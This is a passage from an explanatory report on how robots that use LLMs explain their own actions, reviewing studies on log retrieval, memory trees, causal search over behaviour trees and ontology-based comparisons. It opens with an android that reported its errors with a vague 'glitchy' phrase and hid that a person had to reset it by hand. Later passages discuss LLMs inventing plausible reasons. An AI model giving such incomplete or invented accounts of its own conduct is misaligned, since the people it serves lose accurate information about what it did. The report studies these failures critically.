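Andrea acknowledged technical failures, but always in the same words. Its software logged 113 errors, 50 from requests to ChatGPT that timed out and 63 from conversations that had grown too long for ChatGPT to process. Each time, the android said that its artificial intelligence module seemed "a little bit glitchy" and asked for a second to sort its circuits and retry the request. Retrying might be enough after a timeout, but somebody first had to reset an overlong conversation by hand, which the android did not mention.

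Stiber and colleagues observed how people in a hallway made sense of a robot's errors when it offered no explanation. They programmed the robot to make some errors at random, such as forgetting the coffee capsule, while others were unplanned. People smiled at 60% of the errors and physically helped the robot with 44%. They talked to companions during about half of the errors but to the robot during only 14%, perhaps because it had shown no sign that it could converse.

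People talked about errors and their causes in 9 of the 13 group interactions, and speculated about the robot's actions in 5. Some of these explanations were good. One person saw the robot drop a capsule and predicted that it could not make coffee without one, and the robot then brewed plain water.

Other participants mistook normal behaviour for an error, such as when the robot took two cups at a time so that a full one would not be too hot to hold. Some tried to help, caused an error themselves and blamed the robot. A truthful explanation would have to include the person's action, which the robot could not recognise and had no record of.

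The reactions are well documented, since two people analysed the videos and agreed on how to label them. The researchers infer that people react this way because the robot doesn't do what they expect, and that robots could use these reactions to detect errors. That may be difficult, because nearly half of the 732 sentences people spoke had nothing to do with the robot or its task.

### A person at the controls

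Sometimes a person has chosen the action that a bystander asks about. On 25 October 2026, a humanoid robot made by Faraday Future walked around Brooklyn Bridge Park in New York, danced with visitors and sang to children. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* reports that Hong Rao, the company's chief technology officer, controlled its movements with a small remote while talking to journalists. Mint's *AI robot that could become your child’s babysitter spotted mingling with people* also mentions the remote, citing the New York Post. Moise (2026) observes in *Un robot AI de 89.000 de dolari învață de la oameni* that the robot's appearance in the park therefore does not prove that it can act fully autonomously.

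If a child had asked the robot, "Why did you dance with her and not with me?", the true answer would have been about Rao's choice. A log might have included the command to dance, but not Rao's reason for sending it. An LLM answering for the robot could easily have invented a reason, such as liking the other child's shoes. Rao spoke openly to the press, and it is unclear from the reports whether people in the park knew he was controlling the robot, so there is no evidence that he meant to mislead them. Still, someone who noticed only the robot would have had little reason to look for an operator.

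It can be even harder to tell who is responsible when a person controls the movements and an LLM does the talking. An AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes a humanoid from the same company, with ChatGPT built in, that tried to answer questions on New York's Fifth Avenue. The report does not say who or what was steering it. If a person was, ChatGPT could not have explained why the robot had stopped to stare at a hot dog seller's price list without information from that person. Similarly, the LLM in the robot at the Osaka Expo received information about which button the operator had pressed, but not why.

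A human operator can also supply a robot's words. Axelsson and colleagues, for example, replaced the LLM on their transport robot with an operator who typed its replies, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. The answers became more reliable because the operator knew who was running the experiment. But a passenger who asked the robot how it knew something would have been asking about the operator's knowledge, probably without realising it.

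Other services make it clear that people operate the robots. Falconer (2026) reports in *ANA and avatarin roll out remote passenger support using 'newme' robots* that the airline All Nippon Airways and the company avatarin help passengers at regional airports in Japan through robots that staff operate from Kansai International Airport. A passenger who asks why one of these robots led them to a particular desk can get the reason from the operator who chose that desk. A robot that switches between human and automatic control would need to record which was in charge of each action, so that it could truthfully say, "My operator sent me over here," and let the operator explain why.

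## Answers drawn from the robot's own records

An LLM is less likely to invent reasons for a robot's behaviour if it receives the relevant part of the robot's log along with the question. In such systems, the robot's programs log what they sense, decide and do. Other software stores the entries in a searchable form, picks out those relevant to the question, and passes them to an LLM, which writes the answer. Any step can go wrong, and the listener may not notice, because the LLM writes just as fluently from the wrong entries.

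Before LLMs, engineers either wrote templates that turned log entries into sentences or trained a neural network to answer questions. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture and its Implementation* (2022) describes a network that could answer "Where have you seen the red cup?" from a robot's stored memories. The network searched the memories as lists of numbers. It had learned what the numbers meant during training, so a person could not check an answer by reading them.

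LLMs can read ordinary log text without such training. In *Using Large Language Models for Interpreting Autonomous Robots Behaviors*, González-Santamarta, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2023) asked three language models about start-up, warnings and planning, using logs from ROS 2, a widely used set of tools that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. GPT-4 did best, but the answers were not complete enough for everyone who might ask why or how the robot had acted. Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and colleagues (2024) added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Explaining Autonomy*. Two months later, *Enhancing Robot Explanation Capabilities through Vision-Language Models* (2024) extended the system to use camera images as well as text.

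### What the log must contain

In the invented hospital example, the guide robot took a visitor up a ramp because the lift was too full and the next one would have taken too long. A log that could support a truthful explanation might contain these lines:

| Time | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Route planner | Lift 40 s, ramp 95 s. Chosen: lift |
| 14:02:31 | Camera | People in lift: 3 (image 5127) |
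| 14:02:31 | Lift rule | Maximum 2. Entry refused |
| 14:02:32 | Route planner | Next lift 160 s, ramp 95 s. Chosen: ramp |
| 14:02:33 | Wheels | Started up ramp |

To answer "Why did we take the ramp?", the LLM needs the camera's count, the limit of two people, and the second comparison of travel times. It also needs the first line, which contains the 40 seconds, for the robot to add that it would have taken the lift if there had been two people inside. In the same half-minute, the robot might log hundreds of wheel speeds, laser distances and battery readings unrelated to the decision.

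Many logs would lack some of the useful lines. Programmers usually write log messages to help them find faults, so a route planner might record the route it chose but not the one it rejected. If the log left out the 160 seconds, the LLM could report that the lift was too full, but any reason it gave for the robot not waiting for the next one would be a guess. Love and colleagues note that the detail a robot makes available limits the quality of its explanations, and recommend continuously logging key events in sensing, movement and decision-making. They consider it useful to log more than the expected questions require, because nobody can foresee every question.

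Log entries can also be wrong. If the third passenger was a reflection, "I counted three people" is still a faithful explanation, because the robot acted on that count, but it misleads the visitor about who was in the lift. Hospital staff could use the image number in the log to find the mistake, if the robot had kept the image.

### How a search can miss the reason

A common way to search a log is to convert the question and each entry into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model that does the conversion has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The software then calculates the cosine of the angle between the question's vector, q, and each entry's vector, e:

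similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two texts are by the model's measure. The software passes the highest-scoring entries, perhaps five, to the LLM.

If the visitor asks about the ramp, entries that mention it will probably score highest. "People in lift: 3" doesn't mention a ramp or a route, so it might score lower than an entry about the robot's trip up the same ramp that morning. The LLM could then correctly say that the ramp was quicker than the lift, but leave out the crowd that made the lift slow. Engineers could reduce this risk by numbering each decision and attaching that number to every entry that contributed to it. Once the search had found "Chosen: ramp", the software could use its number to retrieve the other entries.

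A simpler design skips the search and gives the LLM the most recent log entries. Suppose the guide robot's software passes on only the last 5 minutes. This works if the visitor asks her question on the ramp. But if she asks at 14:10:32, 8 minutes after the decision, the entries begin at 14:05:32, when the robot had already been standing outside the ward for more than a minute. The LLM then receives entries only from after the robot stopped, and may again answer that the ramp was more comfortable for her.

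Engineers could easily overlook this fault, because people who test a robot tend to ask about something it has just done. Lengthening the window to 15 minutes would help this visitor but not one who asks on her way out, and it would add irrelevant entries to every prompt. A better design would search the whole log for the trip the visitor means, then retrieve the entries around the time of the decision. If it found none, the robot should say that it has no record.

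### Summaries of a long past

A robot that works every day soon has too many records for an LLM to read at once, so researchers have tried condensing them. *REFLECT* (2023) describes software that summarizes a robot's sensor data at several levels of detail and has an LLM use the summaries to explain failures. As Love and colleagues describe it, the software draws on the robot's plan, sound recordings and descriptions of where objects were. It then checks whether the robot achieved each step of the plan. If a step failed, the LLM explains what went wrong in carrying it out. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the LLM looks for a mistake in the plan. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) takes a similar approach, selecting key events and narrating them as the robot works.

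In *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024) arranged a robot's episodic memory, its record of past events, as a tree. The tree is meant to cover months, whereas failures in a single task may span only minutes. Its lowest level holds raw data, such as images and joint positions. The levels above hold descriptions of the objects in view, then events, then goals, and finally LLM-written summaries of longer and longer periods.

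When someone asks a question, the LLM first receives only the summary at the top of the tree. It can then open the relevant day, a task within that day, and an event within that task, closing any branch that proves irrelevant. If the text at the bottom does not contain the answer, the LLM can have a vision-language model examine the stored image. The designer therefore does not have to set a fixed number of minutes or entries.

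Bärmann and colleagues tested the tree on simulated household episodes of about six minutes each, joined into histories of up to nearly two months. They compared it with putting the whole history into one prompt, and with ReMEmbR, a RAG system that retrieves individual moments. The table gives the share of fully correct answers to 100 questions at each length, and the number of tokens, the pieces of words that an LLM processes.

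| Method | 5 episodes | 50 episodes | 100 episodes | Prompt tokens at 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in one prompt | 32% | 24% | Too long for the LLM | 1,055,000 |
| ReMEmbR | 10% | 7% | 5% | 12,600 |
| Memory tree | 48% | 37% | 34% | 10,200 |

The tree did best and used about a hundredth of the text the single prompt needed. But the questions suited it, because many asked for a summary of a task, while ReMEmbR tended to retrieve single actions such as picking up a mug. On a set of questions about very specific details, created by ReMEmbR's developers, the tree scored only 32%. None of the ten question types in the simulated test was about why the robot had done something, so the results in the table measure how well an LLM can find out what happened and when.

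On recordings from a real humanoid robot, ARMAR-7, the best version of the system answered 43% of 30 questions correctly and another 27% partly. The researchers also examined 20 answers from a version with a different LLM, all at least partly wrong. Finding the right part of the memory was a problem in 19 of them, and 7 involved faults in the tree, such as a summary that read only "performed various actions". If the guide robot's morning were summarised as "guided visitors to wards", an LLM searching for the crowded lift would be unlikely to open that branch.

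A tree that keeps everything also keeps growing. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each item an expiry time. By default, raw data last 15 minutes and records of goals last a day. When an item expires, an LLM rates its relevance, and the software extends its life by the default period multiplied by the rating. The picture of the crowded lift from 14:02:31 would expire at 14:17:31, and a rating of 2 would keep it for another 30 minutes, until 14:47:31. The LLM can also keep an item indefinitely. When the software deletes something, it leaves a marker in the tree so the robot can say it has forgotten.

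The LLM bases its ratings on written rules, which it revises when users say what the robot should have remembered. Across simulations and 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, forgetting reduced the memory's size by 45% and the computing needed to answer a question by 35%. In the simulations, however, forgetting roughly halved the success rate on the first round of questions, which the researchers had timed for after the details expired. The success rate rose in the second round, after the system received feedback on what to remember.

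That arrangement suits a household, where the same person will ask again. A hospital visitor may ask only one question, and if the robot has already deleted the answer, her complaint can help only later visitors. Bärmann and colleagues acknowledge that several users may disagree about what is relevant. A hospital might do better to set its own rule, such as keeping for a month all entries that explain a change of route.

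Their system can also give an outdated answer to someone who asks about a recent event. During several weeks of use on ARMAR-7, new events took 47 seconds on average to reach the memory, and 7.2 minutes at most. The robot answers from the latest finished version of the tree, so if a visitor asked a question halfway up the ramp, the memory might not yet show the robot reaching the lift. The researchers consider such delays tolerable because most questions to the system concern the more distant past. In public, though, people often ask because something has surprised them, and they are likely to ask while it is still happening. A robot could handle questions about both the recent and the distant past by giving the LLM the last few minutes of raw log as well as the tree.

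### Writing from too many entries

Giving the LLM every entry from the task might avoid search errors. Love and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot in a studio apartment. They created 20 situations, including an obstacle in the robot's way, a person refusing to help, and the robot arriving at someone's side from an awkward angle. They varied the task and the wording of the question to produce 180 test cases in total.

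A single LLM given all the logs named the true cause in 73% of cases and stated something false in 28%. The researchers' own system, HEXAR, first chose which part of the robot to ask about and then used an explanation method made for that part. It named the true cause in 97% of cases and stated something false in 7%. It took 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 7.9 for the single LLM, which matters when visitors may leave before they get an answer.

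A third version ran all the specialised methods and had an LLM combine their answers. It found the cause almost as often as HEXAR (92%) but stated something false in 32% of the cases. In one of them, the robot had not moved because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason, while the combined answer also claimed, falsely, that the plan had been wrong, and a listener would have had no way to tell which claim was true.

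HEXAR's advantage depends on choosing the right part of the robot, which it did in 179 of the 180 cases. The researchers had built the situations around five known parts, and for failures the software could pick the part that had reported one. Choosing would be harder if no part reported the failure. The researchers also used a small LLM that can run on a home computer, and a stronger model might cope better with the full logs. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that an LLM will ignore irrelevant information.

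In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga also reports that LLMs analysing robot logs often fail to give good answers consistently, and tries to improve the models with additional training.

Stronger models make mistakes too, at least when they work out the cause from images. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, gave several models the recorded kitchen failures from the REFLECT project, including the camera images and the actions the robot took. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same cause as human experts in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones, as judged by another LLM. Its agreement with the experts on the simulated failures fell to between 66% and 69% when the researchers sampled images at regular intervals instead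 of choosing those in which the scene had changed.

Their results also show that similar wording is a poor test of an explanation. On the real failures, explanations by an older model, LLaVA-NeXT, matched the experts' in wording and topic as closely as Gemini's did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63 for both, but LLaVA-NeXT gave the right cause only 10% of the time. Two explanations can share most of their words and still give different causes, as in "The robot dropped the pot because its grip slipped" and "The robot dropped the pot because it hit the tap."

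Software can catch some errors before the robot speaks. It could check that every number in the answer appears in the retrieved entries, which would stop the guide robot from claiming it had counted five people. To catch an answer that cites a real but irrelevant entry, such as the battery level, the software would also need a record of which entries the route planner had used.

### Explaining what the robot cannot do now

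Software can explain why a robot can't do something at the moment by checking the current state of the robot and its surroundings. *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) describes a system that does this before the robot acts. If someone asks for the utensil next to the bowl, an LLM identifies which object they mean and lists what could prevent the robot from picking it up. It then calls small programs that check, for example, how far away the object is or what the robot is already holding, and uses the results to explain any problem it finds.

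In a simulated household, RAIDER gave a correct explanation in 88.83% of the test cases. An LLM that received a description of the whole scene managed 76.19%. The researchers sorted RAIDER's failures by cause:

- In 47.4% of them, the LLM omitted a necessary check, for instance whether another object was in the way.
- In 26.3%, it had all the information but drew the wrong conclusion, such as failing to recognise that the robot could not pick up a chair.
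- In 21.1%, it did not match the request to the right object.
- In 5.3%, it called a program in the wrong format.

RAIDER's largest group of failures resembles the retrieval failures in the memory tree, although RAIDER checks the current situation and the tree stores past events. In both systems, the LLM most often went wrong because it did not look in the right place. The simulation gave RAIDER accurate information about the objects, so its failures include few of the camera errors that a robot would make in a real kitchen. The LLM was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a newer model might omit fewer checks.

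*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. Model reconciliation means finding where a person's beliefs differ from the robot's stored information and explaining the difference. The robot doesn't need a full account of what the person believes, because the person's question reveals the relevant part. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the green cup?" evidently thinks there is a green cup and that the robot can grasp it.

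The software then makes up to four searches, with an LLM matching the person's words to the robot's own terms:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact possible now? If so, the robot says that it can do it.
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is a missing condition blocking the action? For example, the robot has to be holding a bottle before it can pour from it. If no such condition is on record, the robot explains that it has not learned the action.

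In tests with a digital copy of the robot, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 78.79% of failures caused by a missing condition. Many of the mistakes came from names that made sense only to the robot's developers. For example, they had labelled a kitchen cabinet with its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the LLM sometimes mistook it for a bag from IKEA. After the researchers added a dictionary of unusual terms, accuracy rose to 92.42%. Engineers who want an LLM to read a robot's log should use plain names in it from the start.

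The study tested only 13 situations for locating objects and 11 for missing conditions, each run three times. Each score is the average of two ratings, one from a researcher on the study and one from the same LLM that wrote the answers, although the two agreed closely. No users took part, so it is unknown whether people with motor impairments, for whom the robot is intended, would understand the explanations or find them useful.

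The person can also correct the robot. If it says it can't put a cup in the microwave because the door is closed, she can reply that the door is open, and the software updates its stored information. In the hospital, the visitor could point out that the third passenger was a reflection. However, the wheelchair robot takes corrections from its own user, and a hospital would have to decide whether a stranger may override the camera's passenger count when the limit probably exists for safety.

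### When a neural network makes the choice

An LLM can use the guide robot's log to explain the choice of the ramp because the route planner compares two travel times, and a programmer can have it save them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such comparison to save. It makes a huge number of calculations, none of which has to correspond to a reason such as "the lift is full". Engineers can log the image, the instruction and the movement. They could also save the results of the calculations, but an LLM could not simply read a reason from them as it can from "Next lift 160 s, ramp 95 s".

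*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to explain the behaviour of such networks using only the situations an agent was in and the actions it took. The software learns a compact description of the agent's behaviour, which an LLM uses to answer questions. Participants found the explanations as helpful as those written by a human expert. But Zhang and colleagues call them "plausible", and because the method never examines the network itself, the description can match everything an agent does without matching how it decides.

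Suppose a robot driven by a VLA passes a visitor on the left, and she asks why. "To give you more room" and "because it was the shorter way" would both fit the log. The log can rule out some reasons. For example, if the visitor wasn't in any of the images the VLA had received before the robot went left, the robot was not making room for her. But the log cannot show which of the remaining reasons, if any, made the VLA steer left.

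## Answers computed from the robot's decision rules

A log records what a robot sensed and did, but not what it would have done in other circumstances. If the robot follows explicit rules, software can find this out by rerunning those rules with one input changed. If the choice changes, that input was a cause of it. An LLM then only has to interpret the person's question and put the result into words.

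*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts robots' explanations using Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causation. On the lowest rung, a robot detects that things tend to happen together. On the next, it predicts the effects of its actions, and on the highest it works out what would have happened if something had been different. The question "Why did you do this instead of that?" belongs on the highest rung. The hospital guide robot's log might show that it often takes the ramp at lunchtime, but the rules would have to be rerun to show that its choice depends on the number of people in the lift and not on the time of day.

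### Why not the lift, and why not wait?

A contrastive question compares what the robot did (the fact) with the alternative the person has in mind (the foil). *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drove down road A. Explaining the choice involves supposing that the vehicle had taken another route and looking for a bad consequence, such as a longer journey.

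The visitor the guide robot led up the ramp could have either of two foils in mind. She might be wondering why they didn't enter the lift that had arrived, or why they didn't wait for the next one.

| Question | What the software changes | What it calculates | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not the lift? | 2 people in the lift instead of 3 | The rule now allows entry, and 40 seconds beats 95, so the robot takes the lift | "There were three people inside, and my limit is two. With one fewer, I would have taken it." |
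| Why not wait? | Waiting instead of taking the ramp | 120 + 40 = 160 seconds, against 95 by the ramp | "Waiting would have taken about a minute longer." |

The software answers "Why not the lift?" by changing a condition and checking what the robot would then choose. For "Why not wait?", it changes the choice itself and checks the consequence. Love and colleagues mention a similar method for whole tasks in their paper on HEXAR. That method generates a second plan to contrast with the robot's own.

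If the visitor asks only "Why did we take the ramp?", the LLM has to guess the foil, a problem that *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) calls foil inference. If it guesses wrong, it gives a true answer to a question she did not ask. The robot could make its guess obvious by including the foil in the answer: "I took the ramp instead of waiting for the next lift because it was about a minute quicker." She could then correct the robot if she had meant the first lift.

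### Searching a behaviour tree for causes

A real robot may have dozens of rules, and engineers can't work out every possible question by hand. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe software that finds the answers automatically for robots controlled by behaviour trees. Suppose the guide robot's tree contains these four nodes, which it reaches when the lift arrives:

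1. People check: are there at most 2 people in the lift?
2. Time check: is the lift quicker than the ramp?
3. Enter the lift.
4. Choose the quicker of the ramp and the next lift.

The people check, the time check and the entry are steps in a sequence, which stops as soon as one fails. A fallback node above the sequence runs the last choice only if the sequence fails.

The software first turns the tree into a causal model, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables determine others. Every node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for its result. The result can be success, failure, still running, or, if the node never ran, invalid. Nodes that act also get a variable for the action they chose. Many of the arrows follow from the shape of the tree. For example, the time check runs only if the people check succeeded, so an arrow leads from the people check's result to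 the variable for whether the time check ran.

Engineers have to list what each node reads, what it can change and which actions it can choose, and describe how facts about the world affect one another. A fact can change while the tree is running, so the model has separate variables for its value at different moments. Engineers do not need to write a formula for each node, because the software can run the node's own code with different inputs.

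A question becomes a query of the form why(A, B), where A is the fact and B the foil. Both must concern the same variable or variables, and they can't both be true. For "Why not the lift?", A is "the robot did not run *Enter the lift*" and B is "the robot ran it". The software replays the robot's stored record up to that moment to recover the value of every variable, and then searches for causes:

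1. It discards all variables that could not have influenced whether the robot entered the lift.
2. It gives one of the remaining variables a different value, ignoring whatever normally determines it.
3. It recalculates everything that depends on that variable.
4. If the robot now enters the lift, it saves the change as an explanation.
5. It repeats this for every other value and variable. If no single change works, it tries two at once, then three, up to a set limit.

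When the software changes the passenger count to 2, the people check succeeds, the time check succeeds because 40 is less than 95, and the robot enters the lift. Shortening the lift's journey from 40 seconds to 10 has no effect, because the people check still stops the robot. The search therefore identifies the crowd, not the journey time, as a reason the robot stayed out.

The same search gives travel time as a different reason, one that explains why the robot took the ramp instead of waiting for the next lift. The robot would have waited if the next lift had been due in less than 55 seconds, because 55 + 40 = 95. The passenger count doesn't explain this choice, because with two people in the lift the robot would have entered it and never had to choose between the ramp and the next lift.

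The software can test only a limited set of values for a quantity such as time, so it may miss the exact threshold. If it lowered the 160 seconds in steps of 30, it would try 130, 100 and 70, and report that the robot would have waited if the next lift had taken 70 seconds. That is true, but a visitor could wrongly conclude that 90 seconds would have been too long.

Earlier software for behaviour trees could answer fewer questions. Love and colleagues describe a method by Han and colleagues that answers "Why are you doing this?" by naming a larger task that includes the current action. With this method, the guide robot might say it was on the ramp because it was taking the visitor to her ward, which is true but does not explain why it avoided the lift.

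### Tests against an LLM

Love and colleagues tested their software on a simulated robot that runs a memory exercise. The robot shows a sequence of items, and the user has to repeat it. If the user makes a mistake, the robot might end the exercise because it estimates the user's frustration at 0.8. It would have repeated the sequence if the estimate had been 0.7 or lower. The behaviour tree had 33 nodes, and the causal model built from it had 177 variables and 406 arrows.

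The researchers changed one attribute of the simulated user, for example by setting their memory to zero, and ran the exercise until the robot behaved differently than it had with a typical user. They then asked the software to explain the difference. The software passed if its list of explanations included the changed attribute anywhere. In 4 of the 200 runs the robot behaved no differently, so there was no difference to explain.

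For comparison, two LLMs received descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal relationships, along with the full record of the run and examples of correct explanations. The LLMs had to give a single reason under one version of the prompt, and several explanations with counterfactuals under the other.

| Method | Found the changed attribute | Answers citing variables that did not exist | Average time |
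|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the causal model | 100% | None, by design | 0.5 s |
| phi4, single reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several explanations | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32b), single reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32b), several explanations | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

In a separate test with randomly generated trees, the search also found the changed variable in all 687 usable comparisons. But its perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on a real robot. The simulation obeyed the same causal relationships that the researchers had given the software, and the search tries every single change, so a miss would have pointed to a mistake in the algorithm or its code.

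The comparison also put the LLMs at a disadvantage. In the memory exercise, the search produced an average of 9.7 explanations per question, and as many as 37. An LLM asked for a single reason had only one chance to name the right attribute, so it could fail even if it named a different but genuine cause. When the researchers accepted any cause that the search had found, DeepSeek-R1's single reasons were right 59% of the time, and it gave the correct value for 58% of those.

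Both LLMs were small enough to run on one desktop computer. Love and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of LLMs with separate jobs might do better, though they expect it would still make false statements. Today's largest models might also do better. But researchers would still have to measure an LLM's accuracy for each new model and robot, whereas the search gives a correct answer whenever the causal model is correct.

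The search does not accept ordinary speech, so someone has to write the query, and the result is a set of variables and values. Love and colleagues suggest using LLMs to translate questions into queries and results into ordinary language. HEXAR already uses an LLM for the answer. One of its parts fills in the template "Y occurred because X = x. If X = x\*, Y\* would have occurred instead", and the LLM makes it sound natural. *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) still lists translating spoken questions into queries as future work. It also describes an earlier robot that used this kind of search to explain to passers-by why it had or had not approached them, with templates instead of an LLM.

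### Comparing plans with an ontology

Software can also derive explanations from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things a robot deals with and how they relate. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used one to compare different ways of carrying out a task. A robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives, and the robot left a case for the person when it was unsure whether the case was damaged. The researchers recorded 18 runs with the same person and calculated how long each run took, how many inspections it included, and how many times the robot was unsure.

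The software then used logical rules to compare the runs in pairs and stored the results, such as which run had the lower cost. It also labelled each value typical or atypical. A value was typical if it fell within the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the 18 values for that property, which meant at least 13 values. A run was typical only if all three of its values were.

An existing algorithm called ACXON selected the facts that differed between two runs, at one of three levels of detail, and joined them into text. The text was accurate but tedious, with phrases like "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". At the highest level of detail, it would have taken 12 minutes to read aloud. The researchers therefore told an LLM, gpt-oss:20b, to make the text for all 153 pairs of runs shorter and easier while keeping the meaning.

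| Level of detail | Words before and after | Reading ease before and after (higher is easier) | Similarity to the original (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 → 19 | 87.0 → 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 → 105 | 67.6 → 80.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 → 132 | 48.2 → 84.6 | 0.79 |

When the researchers asked the LLM to shorten its explanations again, those at the highest level of detail fell from an average of 121 words to 61, and their similarity to the original fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

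Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the LLM preserved the meaning, but similar wording can't show this, as with the failure explanations that Gupta and colleagues compared. The score only compares how often each word appears in the two texts, so it doesn't show which facts the LLM left out, added or reversed. For example, "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" would score a perfect 1 against "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X".

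In the paper's example, the LLM kept every number and comparison and added only the harmless detail that the times were in "time units". Another explanation ran to 941 words, listed almost every difference between the two runs, and was much harder to read than the original. The researchers found it by looking through the results, and they recommend that anyone using the method do the same.

A better test would compare facts instead of words. The guide robot's explanation for not waiting contains two times and the claim that one is shorter. Before the robot spoke, software could check that the LLM's sentence included both times, or a fair summary of them, and had not swapped the ramp with the lift. Using a fixed template instead of an LLM to word the explanation would avoid the risk of such errors.

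Comparing plans also doesn't necessarily explain why a robot chose one. The 18 runs differed because the researchers varied how confident the robot had to be and because the person worked in different orders. The robot did not compare 18 plans and pick the best. "The ramp was quicker than waiting" explains the guide robot's choice only because the robot follows a rule to take the quickest available route. If it followed a rule to save battery power instead, the ramp would still be quicker, but that would not be why the robot chose it.

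### Choosing which true cause to mention

A search can return more causes than a listener wants. If a visitor asks "Why not the lift?", the search would find four variables that could each have changed the outcome: the passenger count, the result of the people check, whether the time check ran, and the result of the time check. All four are causes in the model, but the visitor can see only the passengers.

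Love and colleagues suggest several ways to shorten the list, such as favouring likely circumstances or changes that someone could act on. Another is to keep only variables for which every possible change would have altered the outcome. This filter would work badly in the lift example. A fourth passenger would also have kept the robot out, so the software would discard the passenger count. That would leave only the fact that the time check did not run, which would mean nothing to the visitor. A more useful rule for a public robot might be to prefer causes that people can observe.

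*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) describes using planning software and an LLM together to choose what to include in an explanation. As the robot works, a common logging system attaches information to each step of its plan, such as feedback from the navigation software or an image highlighting the areas that influenced a decision. When someone asks a question, the LLM selects the relevant steps and combines the attached information into an explanation.

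In a test with 180 questions about six plans, the LLM selected the plan steps relevant to each question with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of selected steps that were relevant with the share of relevant steps that were selected. Software that compared the questions and steps as vectors scored 0.62, and rules based on grammar and keywords scored 0.02. People phrase questions in too many ways for simple rules to handle, which is a good reason to use an LLM at this stage. In a preliminary study with 30 people, participants seemed to prefer the combined explanations to raw logs or explanations from the planner alone.

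This system chooses between steps of a plan, so it could find the moment when the guide robot turned away from the lift, but another method would have to choose which cause of that decision to mention, the passenger count or the time check. An LLM could choose from a list of the causes that the search had already found. It might choose an unhelpful cause, but it could not invent one if software checked that its choice was on the list.

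### What engineers have to supply

Rules and causal models take work to write, and the explanations are only as complete as the model. If the engineers forgot to record that a node changes a certain variable, the search would miss any cause along that path and give no warning that something was missing.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the work by having software learn causal relationships in simulation, or learn a simpler model that imitates the robot. Love and colleagues warn that an imitative model with no causal relationships built in may identify the wrong cause, picking something that only tends to occur alongside the true one. If the lift were usually crowded at lunchtime, such a model might produce the explanation that the guide robot avoided it because of the time of day.

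The search also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same result. But real sensors are noisy, and a robot may fail to carry out its decision. Love and colleagues want to add probabilities to the model, so that a robot could say what would most likely have happened.

Even with a complete model, the explanation is guaranteed only to match the decision, and the camera may still have miscounted. Love and colleagues recommend wording such as "I believed", which makes clear that the robot's information may be wrong. The guide robot could say "I counted three people" rather than "there were three people", which would present a miscount as fact.

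The guarantee also doesn't cover the LLM's work, which is to turn the question into a query and put the result into words. If the LLM writes the wrong query or reverses a comparison in the answer, the answer will be wrong even if the calculation is correct. Engineers can test both tasks separately, and they are simpler than working out why the robot acted.

Designers may use explicit rules because they expect people to dispute the robot's choices. Krivic and colleagues (2026) propose such rules for shop robots, whose personal recommendations could influence customers without their noticing. An LLM would hold the conversation, but symbolic rules would limit what the robot could recommend, and customers could challenge what it assumed about them.

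### When a model writes the plan or moves the robot

When an LLM writes the plan, engineers may still be able to compute part of the explanation, because software can check the plan against explicit rules before the robot carries it out. If the LLM's plan sent the guide robot into the crowded lift, the people check would reject that step, and the robot could truthfully say that a rule had stopped it. The check would not explain why the LLM had suggested the lift. *Why the Robot Said No* (Sobczak and Kelesoglu, 2026) applies a related idea to LLM-based planning and bases explanations on a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts.

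Engineers can also run the LLM again with one fact in its prompt changed. They would need to run each version many times, because an LLM may give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it chose the ramp in 19 of 20 runs with three people in the lift, but in only 2 of 20 with two people. The number of people would then clearly have influenced the choice, whatever reason the LLM gave. If it chose the ramp in 19 of 20 runs in both cases, the number probably mattered little, at least in that situation. Researchers can run similar tests on the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

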